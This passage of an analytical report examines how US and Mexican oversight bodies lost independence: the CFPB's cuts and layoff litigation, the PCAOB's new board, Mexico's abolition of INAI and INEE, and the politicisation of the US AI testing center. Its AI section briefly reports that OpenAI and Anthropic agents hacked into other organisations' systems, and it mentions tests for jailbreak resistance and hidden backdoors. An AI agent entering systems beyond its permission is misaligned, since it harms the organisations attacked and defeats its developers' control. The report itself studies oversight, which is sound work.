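In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, by seven votes to two. A payday lenders' trade association had argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation. Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and authorises spending for stated purposes. The Bureau's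 funding was therefore secure going into the 2024 election, but the president could still dismiss its director at will.

### A stop-work order

Vought became acting director on February 7, 2025, and within days told staff to stop work. The Bureau's inspector general found that the order paused 274 examinations and 189 monitoring events, according to the National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*. In one pay period that month, employees recorded 115,726 hours of administrative leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on paid leave for the whole period. For three weeks, the office that handles consumer complaints did not monitor or answer them.

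Some supervision resumed in March, but part of that work was closing examinations. An April memorandum called for halving the number of examinations and other supervisory events, with 70 per cent of the effort going to banks and other deposit-takers. That left less for payday lenders, mortgage companies and other non-banks, which no federal bank regulator supervises.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the Bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrawn 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. The Bureau has since conducted fewer examinations than in the past. According to its own figures for the year to June 2026, summarised in Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* (2026), it cut scheduled examinations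 by roughly half.

The table below combines figures from GAO with figures from three other sources. *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026), from the critical newsletter Popular Information, quotes the average number of new cases and the staff totals from GAO's full report. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the number of active cases in early 2025. The number still in court comes from the Bureau's semi-annual report, as described in the National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026).

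| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New enforcement cases | 8 to 56 a year, about 29 on average | 1 from April 2025 to October 2026 |
| Enforcement cases in progress | 34 in early 2025 | 5 in June 2026 |
| Employees | 1,748 in January 2025 | 1,069 in July 2026 |

The one new case was against Synapse, a financial technology company that could not account for between $60 million and $90 million of customers' deposits. The Bureau fined it $1. Synapse was bankrupt, and even a token fine can make its customers eligible for payments from the Bureau's fund for victims.

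The Bureau also released companies from settled cases. It ended 16 final orders in the year to June 2026, most of them after the company had paid what it owed. Navy Federal Credit Union was an exception. In 2024 the Bureau found that it had charged overdraft fees to members with enough money in their accounts, and ordered it to refund $80.2 million. According to Popular Information, the credit union paid its $15 million fine, but the Bureau cancelled the order in July 2025 and the members have received no refunds.

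### Layoffs and the injunction

The ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026), from the bankers' trade association, reports that in February 2025 Vought announced plans to cut the workforce by 90 per cent. The employees' union sued. In late March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the mass dismissals while the case continued. The administration tried again in April, after an appeals court partly loosened the injunction, but Jackson blocked the new plan within days. It would have removed about 88 per cent of the staff, including nine in ten of those in supervision. Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization* also gives the 88 per cent figure.

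GAO noted that a panel of appeals judges ruled for the administration in August 2025 but delayed the effect of its order so that the union could seek a rehearing. The full appeals court then took the case and set aside the panel's ruling. The delay was crucial because a later victory in court might not have brought back staff who had already left.

By March 2026 the administration wanted to keep 556 employees. The ABA Banking Journal puts the cut at 53 per cent of the 1,174 then at the Bureau, while GAO puts it at 67 per cent, evidently measuring from the larger workforce of a year earlier. On June 19 the appeals court refused to let these layoffs begin and sent the plan back to Jackson. The parties then agreed to wait for a new director. An order of July 10 paused the dispute and kept the injunction in force (National Law Review, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*,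 2026).

Even so, the Bureau lost 679 people in eighteen months, almost 40 per cent of its staff. They retired or left voluntarily, so their departures needed no court approval. The Bureau had closed its regional offices and reduced benefits. In May 2026 it announced that all staff would have to work in Washington, a change that *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (Cai, 2026) describes as likely to cause resignations. The move is on hold until a Senate-confirmed director can review it.

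Without the injunction, the Bureau might have had only around 200 employees by the summer of 2025. But an injunction against firing examiners does not require the Bureau to send them to examine banks. The law gives the director wide discretion over which firms to examine and which cases to bring, and judges are reluctant to make those choices for the director.

### The Federal Reserve's losses

Vought immediately used his control of the Bureau's funding, telling the Fed in February 2025 that the Bureau needed no transfer for the next quarter because it already held about $700 million. Later that year, the administration argued that the Bureau could not lawfully ask for more.

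By law, the transfers come from the Fed's "combined earnings". The Fed earns interest on the bonds it owns and pays interest on the deposits that banks keep with it. When interest rates rose in 2022, it began paying out more than it took in, and its losses lasted about three years. In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that "earnings" meant profit, so the Fed had nothing to transfer. On that reading, the Bureau would have run out of money early in 2026 without a vote in Congress.

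The argument has some basis in ordinary usage, since a company's "earnings" are usually its profits, but the word can also mean income. A shop that takes in $100 and pays $110 in rent and wages has made a loss, yet it has still earned $100 from its customers. The Fed had also kept paying the Bureau while running losses, so the new reading contradicted more than two years of practice. Jackson rejected it on December 30, 2025. Transfers start with a request from the director, and the ruling required Vought to make one. In January he asked the Fed for $145 million.

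Congress made a more lasting change in July 2025, when Trump's budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, cut the Bureau's funding cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Fed's 2009 expenses, or from about $823 million to about $446 million a year. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls the cut "a durable constraint". The Bureau's chief financial officer told the court in 2026 that the lower cap would cover the current staff indefinitely, as long as spending grew no faster than an index of employment costs.

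That helps the remaining employees, because the administration cannot easily claim that the cap forces it to dismiss them. But by then the staff was well below its old size. A future director who wanted 1,700 employees again would probably need Congress to raise the cap, so the cut may limit the Bureau long after the stop-work order no longer matters.

### The Byrd rule

The same budget law nearly abolished the Board. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a version that would have transferred the Board's duties to the SEC and ended its fee. Republicans held 53 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, but they could pass this one with a simple majority because it was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill with limited debate.

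The Byrd rule stops the majority from putting non-budget policies into a reconciliation bill. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its effect on policy. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes.

In June 2025 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that transferring the Board's duties broke the rule, and the Republicans dropped the transfer. She also rejected a proposal by Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee to cut the Bureau's cap to zero. They then proposed 6.5 per cent, which she allowed.

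The Byrd rule therefore protected both organisations from formal abolition but did not protect the Bureau's funding. Repealing the Bureau's powers would have taken 60 Senate votes, but a simple majority was enough to cut its maximum income nearly in half. The Bureau's founders had kept its funding out of the annual budget, but a cap on spending is still a budget matter. An agency's founders do not have to do anything to get the rule's protection, since it covers any body whose powers rest on a statute.

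### A new Board

The SEC could change the Board without Congress. The Board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, Trump's SEC chairman. On January 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) announced a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. George Botic, who had been acting chairman, was the only member to stay. Logothetis had spent forty years at Ernst and Young, one of the largest firms the Board inspects. Mark Calabria, another new member, came from Vought's budget office and had been advising the Bureau's director. Congress staggered the members' terms so that they end in different years, but this did little to preserve continuity once the SEC could replace almost the whole Board at once.

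A week earlier, the SEC (2026) had approved a budget for the Board of $362.1 million, down 9.4 per cent from $399.7 million. The fee on companies and brokers fell by 18.4 per cent to $306 million, the chairman's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' pay by 42 per cent. Even with these cuts, most of an inspection programme would remain in place.

The new Board is reconsidering what its inspectors should do. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the Board asked for views on shifting inspections towards firms' quality-control systems, on using more automation and on what its reports should contain. Logothetis also asked which parts of a new quality-control standard, adopted by the previous Board and already delayed, might be unnecessary. Reviewing a firm's systems could be a sensible way to use fewer inspectors, since a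 weak system can spoil hundreds of audits. But it could also mean reading fewer working papers, which inspectors use to check whether work such as counting stock was done.

Enforcement of auditing rules may be moving from the Board to the SEC. In March 2026 the SEC advertised for managers of a new group that would investigate auditors. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the group might replace the Board as the main enforcer, although the SEC has not announced this. The SEC's chief accountant said one reason to prefer his own agency is that the Board must keep its cases confidential until they end, so firms drag them out to postpone bad publicity. In Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* (2026), the official in charge of the group said that there was room for both bodies, and that the group would pursue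 fundamental failures and leave auditors' judgements alone.

If the Board's enforcement shrank as the SEC's grew, the SEC would have achieved part of what the House bill proposed without a change in the law. So far the Board has kept its enforcement division and reorganised it. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that the Board created five specialised units on November 10, including one for international cases.

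### Accountability and cost

The critics' case against the Bureau is mainly about accountability. If voters elect a president who promised lighter regulation, they can reasonably expect the inspectors to change course, and a director whom nobody could dismiss or deny funding would obstruct that change. The Bureau's current leaders add that their predecessors abused their independence. Their fair lending report, quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Spent 2025 Reversing Fair Lending Efforts, Bureau Said in Annual Report*, says the Bureau "was weaponized and had gone beyond its statutory mandate". The Bureau now pursues only intentional racial discrimination with identifiable victims. Its general counsel told the inspector general that the new leaders had needed the 2025 pause to review the work they inherited.

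Defenders reply that Congress gave the Bureau its duties, and a president who disagrees with those duties should ask Congress to change the law. Democrats, in Cai's summary, see the retreat as a gift to industry at consumers' expense. A new director may choose different cases, and even drop some of his predecessor's, without defying Congress. But a plan to dismiss nearly nine-tenths of the staff is harder to describe as a change of priorities, especially when the people behind it have said they want to close the agency.

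The Bureau's treatment of its auditors also weakens its case on accountability. It refused to meet GAO for the first report on the cuts, citing the litigation. GAO made at least five requests between May and September 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*. The Bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, called GAO's first report biased and incomplete but corrected nothing in it. For the second report, the Bureau answered many questions, but none about trends in supervision. It also didn't answer questions about the data in its complaint system, which its general counsel called a "non-existent issue", according to Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*.

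Some supervision may have passed to the states. The Bureau says it will leave firms to states that have ample authority over them and use it. This could avoid duplication, but the Bureau has not said which firms it means and has stopped taking part in joint examinations with states. Money Talks News reports that state officials have stepped up enforcement and hired former Bureau staff. Borrowers' protection therefore depends more than before on where they live.

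The argument over the Board is more about cost. Atkins says its fee "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers. Supporters of the House bill thought the SEC, which already oversees the Board, could do the work more cheaply. The Board's salaries were easy to criticize because, before the cut, its chair earned more than the president of the United States. The law had required the Board to match private-sector pay, on the reasoning that inspectors need to understand audits as well as the auditors do.

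In December 2024 Caroline Crenshaw, then a Democratic SEC commissioner, defended the spending. Her *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget* compares a budget of about $399 million with American capital markets worth about $120 trillion, or roughly $3.30 per million dollars invested. The comparison shows that the fee is affordable, but it is little help in judging whether the inspections are worth the money, because the markets would keep most of their value without them. The fall in the share of deficient audits is better evidence for the Board, though it covers a single year. The defenders' strongest practical argument was that a transfer would have put at risk specialised staff and agreements with foreign regulators, including the one that let American inspectors examine audit firms in China.

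### Before the next Congress

In September 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 21 to approve a bill that would fund the Bureau through annual appropriations instead of through the Fed. The National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* (2026) describes the bill, which would also limit some of the Bureau's supervision to institutions with more than $30 billion in assets. If the bill became law, Congress could cut off the Bureau's money, as it did with Medicare's advisory board.

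The bill lapses if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January. In the title of a December release, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), House Financial Services Committee Democrats claim a sweeping win in the midterm elections and accuse Trump of an assault on the Bureau. A friendlier House could block further cuts to the Bureau's funding and question its leaders, but it could not order a new examination or replace the director.

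Trump's nominee to lead the CFPB, Brian Johnson, cleared the Senate Banking Committee by 13 votes to 11 on September 17. Paoletta, who had disputed the first audit, had been acting director since August 1, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). A confirmed director can keep, revise or withdraw the plan for 556 employees. If the Senate has confirmed nobody by January 3, 2027, the CFPB and the union must tell the court the next day whether the pause in the layoff case should continue.

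## Mexico's constitutionally autonomous oversight bodies

Statutory limits on dismissal protected the two American financial inspectorates until the Supreme Court struck them down. In Mexico, the constitution protected several oversight bodies. Amending it requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each house of Congress and the approval of a majority of the state legislatures, which is about as much legal protection as a democracy can give an institution. Morena, the party of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, won power in 2018 and abolished the national education evaluator in 2019. In December 2024 it passed an amendment to abolish the national transparency institute and several regulators.

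### What autonomy provided

The Instituto Nacional para la Evaluación de la Educación (INEE) evaluated Mexico's schools and education policy. Jaime traces it to a 2002 decree under President Vicente Fox, and a 2013 amendment made it constitutionally autonomous. According to an infographic from the news site López-Dóriga (2018), it was made autonomous because the people who carry out a policy should not also evaluate it.

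The transparency institute, INAI, enforced the right to see public documents and the protection of personal data. Salvatierra and Guevara (2026), in *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México*, write that a 2014 amendment gave it the same rank as the other public powers. Anyone could ask a ministry for its contracts or reports. If the ministry refused or did not answer, the requester had 15 days to appeal to INAI, which had 40 days to decide, or 60 at most. The ministry had to obey the decision and could not challenge it, except that the president's legal adviser could appeal in national security cases.

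The Senate elected INAI's seven commissioners to seven-year terms by a two-thirds vote. INAI decided how to spend its budget, though Congress set the amount each year, and it could challenge laws in the Supreme Court. In El Universal's *Bajan 60% las quejas por negar datos de la Federación*, former commissioner Julieta del Río said that INAI had favoured disclosure in cases of suspected corruption, including the Odebrecht bribery scandal and the Tren Maya, López Obrador's railway project.

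### The end of the education evaluator

Teachers were INEE's most organised opponents. The Senate committee report *Dictamen reforma educativa* (Senado de la República, 2019) justified removing evaluation from the constitution on the ground that most teachers had experienced it as a punishment. Pupils and parents, who stood to gain from better teaching, had no comparable organisation. The constitutional amendment took effect in May 2019.

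The government replaced INEE with a commission called MEJOREDU, with technical autonomy but a different job. Secretaría de Hacienda's *Cuenta Pública 2019*, part of the federal accounts, describes a change from a national system of "evaluation" to one of "continuous improvement". INEE had a case pending in the Supreme Court when it was abolished, but the right to sue gives a body little protection against abolition if its successor takes over the case. Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Controversia constitucional 44/2019* (2019) records that an administrator from MEJOREDU was filing papers in INEE's case by August 2019.

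### Empty seats at INAI

López Obrador did not have the votes to abolish INAI, but the constitution let him object to new commissioners. In March 2023 he vetoed two whom the Senate had elected. A third seat fell vacant soon afterwards, leaving four commissioners when INAI needed five to decide anything. It decided no appeals for 151 days, until the Supreme Court allowed the four to meet without a fifth. By then, 5,994 appeals had accumulated.

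Fixed terms protect officials from dismissal, but they also create vacancies on dates known in advance. These vacancies allowed López Obrador to stop INAI's main work for five months without dismissing anyone or changing a law. A rule that commissioners stay until their replacements take office would have kept the institute working.

### The amendment of December 2024

On February 5, 2024, López Obrador proposed abolishing INAI and six other bodies, although his coalition could not yet amend the constitution alone. In the June elections it won two-thirds of the lower house and came within three seats of two-thirds in the Senate, then closed the gap with defectors. The lower house approved the amendment on November 20, according to Congreso de Tabasco's *Dictamen del Decreto 030* (2024), and the Senate followed within days. By December 11, 21 of the 32 state legislatures had approved it (Cámara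 de Diputados, *Diputados dan último golpe a Inai, IFT, Cofece*, 2024). Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor, published the amendment on December 20. The courts could not intervene because an amendment passed in October had barred them from reviewing constitutional changes.

The table follows the text of the *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024), published in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación.

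| Body | Work | Where the amendment sent the work |
|---|---|---|
| INAI and 32 state institutes | Information appeals and data protection | Internal control offices of each branch of government; separate bodies for parties and unions |
| MEJOREDU | School improvement | Education Ministry |
| CONEVAL | Measuring poverty, evaluating social programmes | INEGI, the autonomous statistics institute |
| CRE and CNH | Regulating energy and hydrocarbons | The ministry in charge of energy |
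| COFECE | Competition | A new authority in the executive, with technical independence |
| IFT | Telecoms and broadcasting | The ministry in charge of telecoms; competition cases to the new authority |

INAI closed in March 2025, when a new transparency law replaced the old one, more than six years after Morena took office. The two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution had protected it until a single coalition could reach that threshold. Abolition then took four months from the first vote, whereas the English Audit Commission, which was protected only by statute, lasted more than four years after ministers announced its abolition.

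The constitution now assigns information appeals to internal control offices, so restoring an autonomous institute would require another constitutional amendment, approved by two-thirds of each house of Congress and most state legislatures.

### Information appeals before and after

Appeals against the federal executive now go to Transparencia para el Pueblo ("transparency for the people"), a unit of the Anti-Corruption Ministry. Congress, the courts and other public bodies have their own authorities. Salvatierra and Guevara count more than 270 such authorities across the country, which have replaced INAI and the 32 state institutes.

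The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 used the national platform for requesting documents to compare the eight months before April 2025 with the eight months after. The first three rows come from the group's *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) and the last from El Universal.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests, eight months | 582,415 | 451,082 |
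| Appeals, eight months | 31,416 | 14,319 |
| Appeals rejected as inadmissible | 2,311 (7%) | 3,573 (25%) |
| Appeals against the federal executive, one year | 15,163 | 5,991 |

These figures overstate the change because the new law suspended appeals for 90 days, which took up most of the first three months of the later period. But even if all 5,991 appeals against the executive arrived in the other nine months, the yearly rate would be about 8,000, little more than half of INAI's. The platform also gives two totals for appeals. Using the higher one, the share rejected as inadmissible still doubled, from 7 to 14 per cent.

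Former commissioners blame the fall in appeals on public discouragement. María Marván, who served on INAI's predecessor, told El Universal that people now face several authorities with different criteria, and that many think a request is not worth the effort. ARTICLE 19 says a deterrent effect is possible but would take more research to establish.

It is harder to say whether people who appeal now win less often, because the two figures for the current system come without matching ones for INAI. Transparencia para el Pueblo says that it ordered a change to the original reply in 49 per cent of cases, and that the institution corrected its reply during the process in another 25 per cent. A group of investigative journalists claims that only 2.4 per cent of appeals end in the complainant's favour, according to Sustaita's *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como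 reservada* (2026). The two figures evidently measure different things. The journalists may be counting only complete reversals, or including appeals to other authorities, but Sustaita does not explain their method.

The evidence from Congress is clearer. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* reports that by July 2026 the Senate's comptroller had resolved 56 appeals without overturning any of the Senate's replies to information requests. It closed 25 of them because the Senate had added to its reply, so some of those people may have received what they wanted. One person asked how much money each party group had received from 2023 to 2025. The Senate directed her to the platform, which did not have the figures. After she appealed, the Senate said the figures were secret because of an audit in progress. The comptroller, which had made them secret, closed the appeal without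 ruling on it.

The new transparency law also raised the number of grounds for secrecy from 13 to 17 and added undefined terms such as "social peace" and "the interest of the State". Officials can keep pending complaints against public servants confidential, and corruption must be proven before it overrides secrecy. Del Río criticised Transparencia para el Pueblo for letting the Education Ministry withhold complaints against its staff, but an independent institute applying this law might have had to do the same.

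So far, though, ARTICLE 19's figures show little increase in formal secrecy. Authorities classified information as reserved in about 0.4 per cent of requests in both periods. The law also kept the deadlines for appeals and the rule that institutions must obey the resulting decisions, and it lengthened the list of information they must publish without being asked.

A person who loses an appeal can still go to court, but that takes time and usually a lawyer. Primera Plana Digital, a news outlet in Sonora, spent four months in litigation with LitioMx, the state lithium company, which had declared its records secret until 2031 on national security grounds. The outlet obtained 401 pages, which showed that the company had invested nothing directly in lithium exploration, extraction or production in 2025.

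A year after the new law, 14 of the 32 states had not adapted their own legislation to the reform. *2026*, an opinion article in Proceso, says Chihuahua funded its transparency institute in full for 2026 and criticizes other states for closing their institutes before replacements were ready.

### The government's reasons

According to Directorio Legislativo's *Following INAI's closure*, the government argued that the autonomous bodies lacked democratic legitimacy and favoured private interests. Voters could not remove INAI's commissioners, and López Obrador had published his bill four months before the election that gave his coalition its majority. The best argument for keeping INAI despite that majority is that its task was to make whoever held power disclose documents, and a ministry that answers to the president has less reason to do so. In Periódico Mirador's *A un año de la desaparición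 del INAI y el vacío generado* (2026), Del Río describes the government as now both judge and party.

Sheinbaum has also accused INAI of corruption, most recently in August 2026, according to Martínez (2026), in *INAI no era la mejor institución*. Its last president, Adrián Alcalá, rejected the charge a day later and said the government had closed the institute for administrative reasons (Mendoza, 2026, *Adrián Alcalá Méndez rechaza acusaciones de corrupción en el INAI*).

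The finance ministry's accounts show that INAI spent 1,033 million pesos in 2024, or between seven and eight pesos per Mexican. The Anti-Corruption Ministry says that the new body runs on 52 per cent of INAI's budget and has saved a billion pesos over two years (Canchola, 2026, *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*). Marván accepts that the change saves money. But the new body does less than INAI, which also heard appeals against Congress, the courts, political parties and unions.

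The amendment requires public bodies to eliminate duplicated functions. Duplication is a weak argument for abolishing INAI, the federal transparency institute, because the reform replaced 33 specialised institutes with more than 270 authorities. Most of these are existing control offices that took on an additional task, so the state did not have to create them, but people now have to work out which one to approach.

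### The trade agreement as an outside constraint

A government with enough votes can amend its country's constitution, but changing a treaty requires the other parties' consent. Many observers thought the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) protected Mexico's competition and telecoms regulators. In March 2021, an American telecoms industry group and 18 other business associations warned that abolishing the telecoms institute would breach the agreement, according to Opportimes' *EU Telecommunications Industry* (2021).

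López Obrador's bill nevertheless proposed to transfer both regulators' powers to government departments. Wilson Center's *Mexico’s Overhaul of its Antitrust Policy and Enforcement* reports that trade partners and experts warned again that this would violate the trade agreement. AméricaEconomía's *Analysts deny that Mexico's new antitrust body is sufficient to comply* (2024) describes the last-minute change the Senate then approved, which created a technical authority for competition. This sequence supports the claim that the trade agreement saved some of the regulators' independence.

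The wording of the agreement supports the claim less well. Its competition rules require each country to maintain a national authority, according to IMCO (2023), a Mexican think tank. They also require fair procedures, but Wilson Center's *Mexico’s Sheinbaum Walks a Fine Line on its Antitrust Reform* points out that they prescribe no institutional design. The telecoms rules are stricter, requiring the regulator to be separate from, and not accountable to, any telecoms supplier. Mexico News Daily's *Economy Minister* quotes that clause and concludes that giving a ministry the regulator's job would appear to violate it, although the minister maintained that the reform complied.

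The constitutional amendment guarantees technical and operational independence only to the competition authority and assigns telecoms regulation to a ministry. If the USMCA's wording had determined the design, the telecoms regulator should have received the stronger guarantee. Congress created a separate telecoms commission in 2025, but only through ordinary legislation, and Mexico Business News' *USMCA and telecoms key issues* still listed the regulator's autonomy as an issue in talks on the agreement.

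The agreement probably mattered mainly because foreign companies and governments could invoke it. Nearly 52 per cent of the competition commission's merger reviews in 2023 involved foreign entities, which had much to lose from a politicised regulator. INAI and INEE had no comparable foreign constituency. The government also had its own reason to treat the bodies differently, because INAI exposed government records while a competition authority investigates companies.

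The new National Antitrust Commission is attached to the Economy Ministry but has five commissioners and its own assets, according to Mondaq's *Major antitrust and economic competition reform in Mexico*. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* describes the reform as the end of constitutional autonomy and a centralisation of power under the executive. Early practice looks better than that description implies. In *Mexico's new competition authority after the 2025 reforms* (August 2026), Loubet Mezquita and Fuentes Andersson, lawyers at a Mexico City firm, found technical continuity with the old commission and more assertive enforcement, though their assessment covers less than a year of the new commission's work.

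## The US AI Safety Institute from 2023 to 2026

The office that tests frontier AI models for the US government has never had its own statute, let alone the constitutional status that Mexico's oversight bodies had until one coalition grew large enough to take it away. The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The office is still open but has no permanent director, and since the summer of 2026 it has published little about the models it tests.

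The center also lacks the powers of an inspection body, so it sees only what developers agree to show it.

### A reporting duty and a voluntary office

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and what their own safety tests had found.

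The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. The administration announced the institute separately two days later, as a part of NIST that would do much of this work. NIST sets few binding rules and companies are used to working with it, which suited it to voluntary testing. But the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American industry.

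In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, though no law required them to. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skills useful in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published the results.

### What revocation ended

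The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the companies' duty to report. The institute, whose work with companies was voluntary, survived because the Commerce Department had created it and could keep it.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, he wanted it to focus on demonstrable security risks and international standards, and critics feared it would neglect wider social harms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, also treats the renaming as a substantive change.

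The mission did change. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the center will focus on. The center also evaluates foreign systems for hidden backdoors and is supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which is an unusual task for a safety tester. The emphasis on security was less of a break, since the institute had already set up a task force on national security testing under Biden.

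For more than a year after the change of political control, the center kept working and grew in some respects. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* advertised for staff and guest researchers to help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. In 2026 NIST reported that the center had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and would help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems before federal offices used them.

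CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements between the center and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. The new agreements covered tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, the center then had agreements with five developers, up from two under Biden.

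### The contest for control in 2026

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

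By then the center had lost much of its freedom to publish. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and security officials wanted more say over how the government tested them. Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of new models. In June, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had instructed the center to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The center continued its internal testing. The White House had also made the center take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

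This was partly a dispute within the administration. Some officials were annoyed that the order assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the center's role. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, would slow the release of new models.

In October, The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

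### The Associated Press findings

On November 8, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had about $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

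The center still published some work after the reported instruction to stop. On July 17, weeks later, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It found that the model might resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. On November 24, NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. "Uplift" is the extra help that an AI system gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon. Neither document is a safety assessment of a new American model.

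There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals, and some tests draw on classified information. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials softened a finding to suit a company or the president, which worries critics quoted by the Associated Press. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter also draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

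Other people thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center could use more money, since the board that inspects the auditors of American companies has a budget 36 times as large, even after its 2026 cut. Testing is also becoming harder, because many AI systems now act as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person's guidance. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only that the booking exists will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

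In Bednar's terms, the White House had gained control of the center but had not yet added to its capacity. Any new funding would depend on the president's continued interest. A better-funded center that reported only to him might advise him better about frontier models but share less with everyone else.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed a safety accord after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also said they would try to stop their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's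 new 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists internal evaluations of models and oversight by company boards among the promises.

These promises are voluntary, so the accord does not mandate audits. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Consumer law might offer a little leverage, since a company that advertised an audit it never had could face a deception claim. A company that openly stopped its audits would face much less risk of such a claim.

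The accord also leaves the government's testers without a clear role. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what purpose government testing serves if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. The center could check the auditors' work, as the accounting board does, and decide who is competent to conduct audits. It would need legal powers to do this reliably, because AI companies can currently limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using its services.

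### The Super Intelligence Force

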